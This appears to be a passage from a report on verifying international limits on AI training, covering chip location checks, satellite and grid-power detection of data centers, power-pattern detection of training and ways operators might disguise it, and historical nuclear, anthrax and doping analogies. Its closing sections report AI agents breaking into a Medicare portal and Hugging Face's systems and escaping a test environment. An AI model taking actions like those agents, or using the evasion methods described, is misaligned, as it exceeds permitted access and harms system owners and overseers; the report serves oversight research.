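Chips could also report their location remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature made with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time taken for the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

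maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip can be at most 150 km from a server for each millisecond it takes to respond. If it responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km, which rules out mainland China. A slower response proves little about the chip's location, because network congestion can also cause delays.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies theft of the chip's secret key as the main security problem, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. The method would also require new chips or an added processor on existing ones. If an owner disconnects a chip, it cannot answer, so inspectors would have to treat a long silence as a reason to visit. Verifying a chip's location also does not show what it is computing.

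The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on restricted chips within 180 days of becoming law and make exporters report signs of diversion. Nvidia has developed location software that customers can choose to install, which helps honest owners find missing chips but does little about a buyer who intends to cheat. China may also resist location checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and remote shutdown features in the company's chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had such features.

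### Chinese chips and chips already sold

If China made enough AI chips at home, a covert Chinese project would leave few foreign sales records, much as the Soviet biological program did. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That was small compared with Nvidia's output, but even a tenth of Huawei's chips would be more than enough for a training run that violated MIRI's limit.

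Chinese production still depends partly on foreign suppliers, so their records could reveal something about its scale, but suppliers can be deceived. In 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC traced the component to an order from another Chinese company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research group, later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million such components. The purchases had succeeded before TechInsights examined the finished product.

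The United States would have a similar advantage if it cheated. Chinese inspectors would depend heavily on sales records from American companies, and Washington could order those companies not to share them. Factory records in Taiwan would provide a partial check, but only if inspectors could see them.

Chips sold before an agreement would be a problem no matter who cheated. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, an initial declaration that omitted 1 percent of them would leave 100,000 undeclared. A single owner with all 100,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months without buying more.

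This hidden stock of chips would become less useful as some failed and newer ones outperformed the rest, though better algorithms would partly offset the loss. Tracking new sales would therefore matter more over time. In the first few years, inspectors would also have to search old invoices, as they did in Iraq, and ask each buyer to show where the chips had gone.

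## Satellites, power use and other remote measurements

A hidden project needs buildings and electricity, and outsiders can sometimes detect both from a distance. Satellites photographed South Africa's nuclear test site, two Iranian enrichment plants and a Syrian reactor before the public knew about them. In most of these cases, analysts needed another source to learn what the site was for.

Satellite images can probably reveal most data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 AI chips. Electricity records could reveal far smaller sites if utilities report their data honestly to inspectors.

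### Four nuclear sites seen from orbit

In July 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed a military range in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, where engineers had drilled two deep shafts for underground nuclear tests. Moscow told Washington in early August, and American images soon confirmed the preparations. The site was fairly easy to interpret because few other projects need deep shafts on a remote, guarded range. Under pressure from the United States, France and other governments, South Africa denied planning a test and abandoned the site.

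The images could not show how far the program had progressed. South Africa had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and its engineers were preparing a rehearsal with a core that could not produce a nuclear explosion. After losing the site, they built their six weapons indoors, where satellites could not see them.

The first public clue about Natanz, in Iran, came from an opposition group that exposed the site in August 2002 and described it as a factory for reactor fuel. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security then bought commercial satellite images and concluded that December that it was probably an enrichment plant. The images showed two enormous underground halls with thick walls, which would be unusual for a fuel factory. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw centrifuges.

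It helped that the satellite images were taken before the builders covered the halls with concrete and earth, because later ones would have shown much less. Satellites also did not reveal that Iran had already tested centrifuges in an ordinary-looking workshop in Tehran, where inspectors later found telltale uranium particles.

Western intelligence agencies watched the tunnels at Fordow for several years before their governments exposed the site in 2009. A tunnel can hold missiles or a command post as easily as centrifuges, and American officials said they had waited until they were confident of the site's purpose. The IAEA then obtained older commercial images that showed construction between 2002 and 2004, so evidence of the digging had existed for at least five years, but few people had a reason to look there.

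Syria went further and disguised its reactor at Al Kibar. Builders added outer walls and a false roof, which hid its resemblance to a North Korean reactor. After learning that Syria and North Korea were cooperating, American analysts searched the region and found the building in satellite images but could not identify it. In spring 2007, Israel shared photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building. The photographs showed the reactor's steel lining and the openings for its control rods and fuel.

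Israel bombed the reactor that September, about six years after the project began. American officials were confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, partly because they had not found a plant to extract its plutonium.

News reports can also tell analysts where to look. *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear* (Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi, 2018) describes how one Iranian news story led to a nuclear waste facility near the town of Anarak. Images of the area also revealed a small new ore-processing plant beside a mine that contains uranium. Pabian and colleagues point out that without such a clue, analysts do not know whether a secret program exists or what it would look like, so they cannot easily choose what to search for.

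### Why pictures of biological plants settled little

American satellites photographed Soviet biological facilities for decades. Analysts could see heavy security, storage bunkers and buildings for test animals, but a vaccine plant may have all of these. The decisive evidence was what the fermenters contained and how the Soviets planned to use it. The images could support suspicion, but the specifics came from Pasechnik's account.

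Iraq's main anthrax factory, Al Hakam, survived the 1991 Gulf War because the American-led coalition did not know what it was. Iraq later told inspectors that the plant made animal feed.

Analysts can also mistake harmless equipment for evidence of a weapons program. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the United Nations Security Council satellite images of an Iraqi site and said that one vehicle in them was a decontamination vehicle for chemical weapons. When inspectors checked such vehicles on the ground, they found water trucks and fire engines.

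### Nuclear tests are easier to recognize

A nuclear explosion has few innocent explanations. It produces different seismic waves from an earthquake because it pushes rock outward in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Analysts can locate an explosion by comparing when its waves reach different stations.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its International Monitoring System already operates. Baker describes the system as a network of 300 stations that pick up sound and shock waves or sample the air for radioactive material. It detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield equivalent to less than 1,000 tons of conventional explosive and took place before the network was complete.

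These successes show how sensitive the network is, but North Korea was not trying to keep its tests secret. It was harder to determine what happened in 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean far south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many intelligence analysts thought it was and suspected Israel. No government has acknowledged a test there.

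In February 2026, an American official accused China, which has signed but not ratified the treaty, of conducting a secret test on June 22, 2020. The organization that runs the monitoring network said its sensors had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but that it could not determine their cause from the data. Another American official said a station in Kazakhstan had measured an explosion of magnitude 2.75.

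A common approximation for explosions in hard rock relates magnitude to yield in kilotons:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

A magnitude of 2.75 normally implies only about five tons of explosive. However, a large underground cavity can muffle an explosion by a factor of up to about 70, so the seismic reading alone cannot rule out a blast of nearly 400 tons.

The allegation remains unconfirmed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that American officials had raised their doubts in confidential talks with China, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). China denies the charge, and *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, praises the country's 30-year moratorium on testing.

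On September 30, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). The experiment imitated a muffled nuclear explosion (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

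An AI training run produces nothing like the blast of a nuclear test. It draws power and gives off heat for weeks or months, but so do many lawful activities.

### What images show about data centers

Nearly all the electricity that AI chips use turns into heat, so a large data center needs a lot of cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI maps these sites, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

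Analysts estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Analysts can get the estimate wrong by misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans but can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

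Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news stories and existing databases, and then studies images of them. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in a Mississippi county, analysts searched the county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The project concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those it covers are in the United States, so owners are not necessarily hiding the rest. An intelligence agency with more money and its own satellites could probably map a larger share.

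The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also finds that images are better for monitoring known sites than for discovering new ones. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. That spring, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, the Memphis data center of the AI company xAI. The federation reports that 15 were permitted, and xAI began removing turbines after public complaints.

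Inspectors could use images in the same way to catch a false declaration about a site's size. It is harder to learn who uses the chips and for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has computing power equal to 199,000 H100s. It also lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as "speculative".

### How small a site satellites can find

The 10 MW threshold comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who drew on researcher Joshua Clymer's tests of image-recognition software. The software recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. At about 10 MW, the cooling equipment starts to look out of place on a fairly small building, while the equipment at a 1 MW site looks ordinary.

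Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that more effort or classified methods might find smaller sites. They also assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, they think inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The size of training run that satellites can detect matters when choosing a treaty limit. The hardware for a run just large enough to violate MIRI's limit could fit in a shipping container, and satellites would have almost no chance of finding it. A run of 10²⁷ operations at a single site would be difficult to conceal.

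Infrared cameras can help show whether a building is in use. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales page for Satellite Vu's thermal satellite images, claims that the images show when a data center starts operating. That could help inspectors tell an empty building from a working data center. But chips that answer users' queries also produce heat, so the heat could come from permitted work.

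*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests combining ordinary and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. It warns that inspectors would still struggle to find data centers that were underwater or otherwise well hidden.

### Finding small sites through the power grid

Electricity records could reveal sites that satellites miss. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how well American utilities could find groups of AI chips as small as 16 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would leave groups up to that size unregistered.

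Each H100 draws about 1 kilowatt (kW), including its share of the server's power, so 16 draw about 16 kW. Assuming cooling adds 60 percent, the total is about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so the site would use as much electricity as about 20 households. That would be conspicuous in a home, so the plausible locations are commercial and industrial buildings.

About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. To narrow the list, Parshall also considers how steady the demand is:

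load factor = average power / peak power

A typical business closes at night and has a load factor (average power demand divided by peak demand) of about 0.5. Training runs around the clock, so its load factor is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A small AI site with its own meter would therefore usually stand out, and inspectors could visit the few ordinary businesses with similarly steady demand.

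Utilities could also look for a sudden rise in demand on the roughly 200,000 lines that leave local substations. In measurements from the Caltech campus in California, a 26 kW increase would be seven to eight times the background variation at night. During the day, other equipment caused increases of 30 to 53 kW, which could hide a 26 kW increase. Parshall could not find public data from the kind of meter that utilities normally use on these lines, so it is uncertain how precise those meters are in practice.

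Utilities have found hidden users of about this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power entering each part of the grid with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This is encouraging, but a hidden user who paid for metered electricity would not create a gap between those two figures.

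A small AI site that shares a meter with a much larger electricity user is harder to find. Parshall assumes that a smaller host's records would look suspicious, and so considers hosts that use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips. Electricity data can narrow down the possible hosts, but inspectors would have to visit some of them in person. In most scenarios, they would visit fewer than 30,000 hosts a year.

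### The power needed for a very large run

Parshall also calculates what it would take to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations within about two years. The calculation assumes that an H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training achieves 40 percent of that rate, and that the chips never stop:

chips needed = 10²⁷ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 740 days × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 20,000

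At one site, 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 MW including cooling, as much power as 26,000 households. That is well above the threshold for satellite detection. The chips alone would need at least 4,000 square meters of floor space.

The two-year period assumes that a treaty has slowed progress in AI. At the current pace, a developer would do better to wait for better chips and methods than to start a run longer than about four and a half months. To finish in that time, the developer would need more than 100,000 H100s and about 170 MW. A longer run needs less power but gives inspectors more time to find it.

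### What the grid analysis assumes

Parshall excludes off-grid power, so the results do not apply to a site that generates its own electricity. Large generators may be visible from the air, as the turbines in Memphis were, but small ones may not. Newer chips would also be harder to find, because they could match the computing power of 16 H100s while using 15 to 18 kW instead of 26 kW. The inspection estimates assume that inspectors recognize every hidden site they visit.

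A more basic assumption is that the electricity data are accurate. That is reasonable when a government is looking for violators in its own country, although privacy law may limit its access to customers' meters. But if the government itself were cheating, it could withhold or alter its utilities' records, so foreign inspectors could not rely on them.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which doubts that power use would reveal even a site with 5,000 H100s. Such a site draws about 6 MW, over 200 times as much as Parshall's smallest case. But *Mechanisms* assumes the government is hiding the chips, while Parshall assumes it is looking for them.

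### Recognizing training from a site's power use

Once inspectors have found a data center, they need to know what its chips are doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a power meter could distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries.

Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. Their power use falls during each exchange, so it rises and falls in a regular pattern. Chips used for inference handle requests that arrive at different times, so their power use usually fluctuates less regularly.

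The rhythm of training drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can track a changing frequency. Their software divides a recording into short overlapping segments and measures how strongly power fluctuates at each frequency. It then searches for a slowly changing frequency that stands out across the whole recording.

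The researchers had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility, so they simulated one. One large job received 90 percent of the power allotted to computing, and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The large job was training in half the simulations and inference in the other half. The main test used 200 five-minute recordings of each kind. The researchers then tried eight ways an operator might disguise training.

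| Simulated test | Training detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, no disguise | 96–100% | 1% |
| Five minutes, most effective disguise | 27% | 1% |
| One day, most effective disguise | 87% | 0.1% |

A 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would be too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 of these periods, so a data center with no large training run would set off about three alarms a day. The one-day test combines the evidence from all the periods into one decision. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 percent, slightly above the intended 0.1 percent.

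In an experiment with a small language model, the most effective disguise required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. But the test would probably never have caught 25 of the 26 disguised runs that escaped detection for a day, however long it continued.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Many American smart meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour, so inspectors would have to install their own and protect them from tampering.

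These detection rates come from simulated data, so they are only predictions about real data centers. The model of power use during training is based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real site. Experiments with real chips give the predictions some support. In one cited by Kimpson and colleagues, a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, though inspectors would rarely have such close access.

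Other repetitive work, including some large-batch inference, can also trigger the detector. Equipment that smooths a site's power use to protect the grid could erase the rhythm, and inspectors would then need to place a meter closer to the chips. The method also cannot show whether a training run exceeds a treaty limit. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look at the site's records but would not prove a violation.

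### When training is spread across many sites

Distributed training makes remote detection harder because each site can be smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 MW, which is below the size at which satellites are known to detect sites reliably. According to the paper, a government could probably accept the loss of efficiency from splitting up the training, put at 30 percent for illustration.

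The technique's limits are still uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between chips. It warns that if the technique keeps improving, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade.

MIRI's draft treaty originally counted networked chips as a single cluster, but inspectors who found one small site might have struggled to prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes simulations of this problem and adds to the treaty a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the total memory of an unregistered cluster's AI chips. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run and means the run needs five times as many sites.

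More sites also give inspectors more chances. If each site has the same independent probability, d, of discovery, then for n sites:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each. It would also need at least one or two full-time technicians to repair the equipment. If inspectors had a 2 percent chance of finding each site, they would have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130. If there were only 20 sites, that chance would be 33 percent.

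The formula overestimates the chance of detection if the sites share a protection, such as a government that keeps inspectors out of all of them. Finding one site also may not reveal the others, as the many unknown locations in Iran's weapons program showed. MIRI hopes inspectors could use network records at one site to find the rest, but they would first need access to the building and its computers.

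## Accidents, environmental samples and drug tests

Banned work can leave traces that the people running it fail to contain or clean up. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military site and killed at least 66 people. Inspectors have found uranium dust at Iranian sites years after the work there ended, and chemists have found steroids in urine samples that had been frozen for years. Investigators can identify the banned substance itself from such traces, which they can seldom do from a satellite image or an invoice.

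An AI training run leaves no residue of this kind. It produces a computer file, and outsiders may learn nothing about the model until it does something they can see. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, and the company took almost three months to tell the government.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On April 4, 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began falling ill with anthrax. Those who died usually did so within about three days. Health workers disinfected homes and vaccinated tens of thousands of residents, officials burned uninspected meat at highway checkpoints, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

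Soviet doctors later described 96 cases of anthrax, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. People get intestinal anthrax by eating infected meat, so these diagnoses fitted the official explanation that local animals had caused the outbreak. Anthrax of the lungs would have suggested that the victims had breathed in spores.

Rumors of a germ accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1979 reached the West within six months through Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and signs of a visit by the Soviet defense minister. The United States concluded that the site had released anthrax. The Soviet news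 agency TASS called the accusation a lie.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to review the evidence, thought the meat explanation was plausible. According to textbooks, anthrax developed within about a week of exposure, but people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for six weeks. Contaminated meat kept in refrigerators could have infected people over that period, whereas a cloud of spores would have passed in hours. American analysts proposed that the first victims had inhaled spores and later ones had eaten contaminated beef. Meselson objected that the intelligence reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American physicist living in the city at the time had also noticed nothing unusual.

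Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalled having no firm belief and wanting to go to Sverdlovsk to find out. The Soviet government did not let him.

### How scientists traced the release

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in 1993. The researchers had no hospital records, so they relied on a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families. They also used gravestones, notes from 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and victims' relatives. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

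The team had home and work addresses for 66 of these 77 patients and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the release. They had attended military reserve classes at a base inside the strip, and the classes began on Monday, April 2. The first recorded illness came two days later, so the exposure probably happened between those dates. Archived weather reports from the city's airport showed that in this period the wind blew along the strip only on April 2. It seldom blew that way again that month.

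Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages farther south along the same line, up to 50 km from the compound. Contaminated meat could not easily explain why human and animal cases followed the direction of one day's wind.

The autopsies showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing illness. This explained the late cases and removed Meselson's main reason for doubting an airborne release.

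It was much harder to estimate how many spores had escaped. About 2 percent of the workers in one factory building, 2.8 km from the compound, had died. The researchers used a standard relationship between dose and deaths:

share killed = Φ(0.7 × log₁₀(dose / 8,000))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 8,000 spores is the dose assumed to kill half of those who inhale it. A death rate of 2 percent corresponds to a dose of nine spores per person. Using a model of how the cloud spread, this dose implies a release of about four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Different assumptions about the deadliness of small doses gave a figure 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

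American weapons experts thought this estimate was far too low and argued that pounds of anthrax had been released. The amount mattered because a few milligrams could have come from permitted vaccine research, while pounds would indicate weapons production. Meselson and colleagues had established where the spores came from but not what the site was doing with them. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat defector, said Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale. According to Wampler and Blanton, people involved in the program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

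The accident quickly raised suspicion but did not stop the program. Soviet leaders moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. In 1971, a smallpox outbreak that some experts trace to a Soviet weapons test killed three people in the Kazakh port of Aralsk. It remained almost unknown in the West until 2002.

### Uranium particles

Inspectors can also look for traces without waiting for an accident. Nuclear sampling depends on the principle that every process releases some material, however well operators seal the equipment, according to *Environmental sample analysis*, a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

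IAEA inspectors developed environmental sampling in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when they wiped equipment from a wrecked facility with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, which revealed what the plant had done. Inspectors now use 10 cm cotton squares, and the IAEA says its laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on them. It removes identifying details before sending samples to partner laboratories, so the analysts do not know which country a sample came from.

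Laboratories measure the ratio of two types of uranium, U-235 and U-238. U-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, 3 to 5 percent of most reactor fuel, and around 90 percent of the uranium in a typical bomb. Analysts measure particles individually because an average can hide a few enriched ones. If a sample contains 999 natural particles and one equally heavy particle enriched to 90 percent, the average is only 0.8 percent.

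The IAEA (2025) reports that its inspectors visited three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found processed uranium at all of them. One was Varamin, which Iran had stopped using in about 2003. Another was Turquzabad, a warehouse site that Israel's prime minister had publicly named in 2018. At a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil by 2004, leaving little to sample.

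The IAEA concluded in May 2025 that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and the third sampled site, Marivan, were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* identifies that programme as Iran's nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s. The IAEA also found that Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad until 2018, and does not know where it went. Iran replied that its security services had found signs that sabotage had contaminated the sites.

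Particles can have an innocent or misleading origin. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment in 2003, Iran said the parts had arrived contaminated from abroad. Tests on parts from Pakistan later supported that explanation for most of the particles.

The technique works only if inspectors know where to go and can get in. Israel's 2018 seizure of Iran's nuclear archive provided leads to the undeclared sites. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, according to an AP report in Newsday.

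### How a drug test works

Drug testers usually arrive without warning. The athlete urinates under observation and divides the sample between two bottles, A and B. The laboratory opens bottle A, separates the chemicals in it, breaks them into fragments, and measures the fragments' masses. It compares the results with those of known drugs and their breakdown products. If it finds a match, the athlete can ask for a test of bottle B.

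A test can miss a doper because the drug has already left the body or because the laboratory doesn't know what to look for. The period during which a test can find a drug is its detection window. If an athlete takes a drug once in a year and faces n tests on random days, then for a window of w days:

chance of a positive test = 1 − (1 − w/365)ⁿ

Three tests a year have a 1.6 percent chance of catching an athlete if the drug stays detectable for two days, and a 29 percent chance if it stays detectable for 40 days. Small doses of EPO, the hormone that increases red blood cells, can become undetectable within a day or two.

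The athlete biological passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, addresses both problems by looking for a drug's effects. It tracks each athlete's blood over time. One of its measures combines hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, with the percentage of red cells that are newly formed:

score = hemoglobin in grams per liter − 60 × √(percentage of new red cells)

An athlete with 150 grams of hemoglobin per liter of blood and 1 percent new red cells scores 90. A transfusion raises hemoglobin, and the body responds by making fewer new cells. If hemoglobin rises to 165 grams and new cells fall to 0.4 percent, the score rises to 127.

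Software compares an athlete's results with the range for similar athletes, then narrows the expected range as more of the athlete's samples arrive. It flags results outside the range that should contain 99 percent of the athlete's clean values. Experts then consider explanations other than doping, such as illness or training at altitude. Careful dopers can take small doses that keep their results within the range.

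### A syringe and a freezer full of samples

In June 2003, the American sprint coach Trevor Graham anonymously sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a used syringe. Chemists at Don Catlin's laboratory in Los Angeles found in it a steroid that they named tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG. No drug test could then detect THG, because the usual way of preparing urine for testing broke the molecule down.

Catlin's team made a reference sample and developed a test that kept the molecule intact. Laboratories then retested urine they had already cleared, including samples from that summer's US track championships, and found THG in several athletes' samples. The drug came from BALCO, a Californian supplement company. Like the defectors from secret weapons programs, the coach supplied the missing information, but here the chemists could use it to search for other violators.

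The International Olympic Committee stored samples from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Olympics for years and retested many of them with better methods. Laboratories caught only about ten athletes during the London Games, but the International Testing Agency counted 73 violations from the retests. Athletes lost 31 medals because of the London retests and roughly 40 more because of the Beijing ones.

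Many of the new positives involved old steroids. Chemists had discovered breakdown products that stay in the body for weeks, so tests could detect steroid use much longer afterward. Grigory Rodchenkov, who helped Russian athletes evade tests, co-wrote the research behind one of the detection methods.

Scientists have also studied autopsy tissue that pathologists in Sverdlovsk had kept. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) used the tissue to place the anthrax strain in the bacterium's family tree. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reconstructed the strain's genome and found no sign of genetic engineering.

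A violator who can defeat today's tests therefore still has to worry about future ones, as long as someone else keeps the evidence. This may deter an athlete, who can lose a medal years later, but it would do less to deter a government that expected a secret AI model to give it a decisive advantage before anyone discovered the model.

### What a training run leaves behind

An unexpectedly capable model could suggest that its developer had broken a computation limit, much as an abnormal blood score suggests doping. But algorithms keep improving, so the developer might have reached the same ability within the limit. Developers can also improve a model with little computation by training it on a stronger model's answers.

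A model's writing can help identify it. Mingjie Sun and colleagues showed in 2025 that software could tell, with about 97 percent accuracy, which of five leading chatbots had written a passage. The software learned from examples of each chatbot's writing, so it has the same weakness as a drug test that looks only for known drugs. A secret model would not be among the examples, though its writing might resemble that of a related, known model.

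Even a model's own statements can be misleading evidence of how it was trained. After its release in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Its developer might have trained it on answers taken directly from ChatGPT, but it could also have learned this from the many ChatGPT answers posted on the internet.

Computer logs are better evidence because they can show when chips ran, how many worked together and for how long. But the developer normally holds these logs and can delete or alter them. Outsiders have independent records only when a model connects to someone else's computers.

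### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI's internal models did that repeatedly in 2026. In one case, staff asked an agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, to research public spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get data from one government website, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved non-public files and wrote a test file to the server. Investigators have found no evidence that it accessed personal information.

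Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from government emails, with dates in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days after breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 24 | Australia announces the breach | 97 |

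OpenAI found the breach by searching records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It waited about four more weeks to report the breach, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message a day and a half later. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable.

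Outsiders had noticed another incident sooner. In July, the AI platform Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but could not tell which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI identified its own models as responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the breach mainly to a research model used only internally.

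Once people knew what to look for, they found older traces. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined the public records of a web security service. They found similar agent activity from March 6, at least two months before any previously reported incident, and weaker evidence from November 2025. They linked some of the activity to OpenAI based on targets, tactics and timing. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security traced six months of agent activity across 55 websites in an investigation begun only days earlier.

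None of this was covert training. OpenAI is a well-known company that openly develops new models, and it confirmed its role when the evidence pointed to it. A government hiding a project would probably say nothing, and investigators would then not know whose agent they had found. The records also show what the agents did but not how much computation was used to train them, so they could not prove that a limit such as MIRI's had been broken.

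### If nobody outside ever uses the model

A covert developer could avoid most of these traces by keeping the model off the internet. Software barriers may not be enough, since the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw. Physically disconnecting the computers would be much safer, but it would make some work harder because developers often train agents by letting them search the web. A large saved copy of the web could partly replace live access.

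The owner could still benefit from a disconnected model, because staff could carry the results out and present them as human work. If the owner used the model to plan a cyberattack, the victim might notice the attack without learning that a prohibited model was involved.

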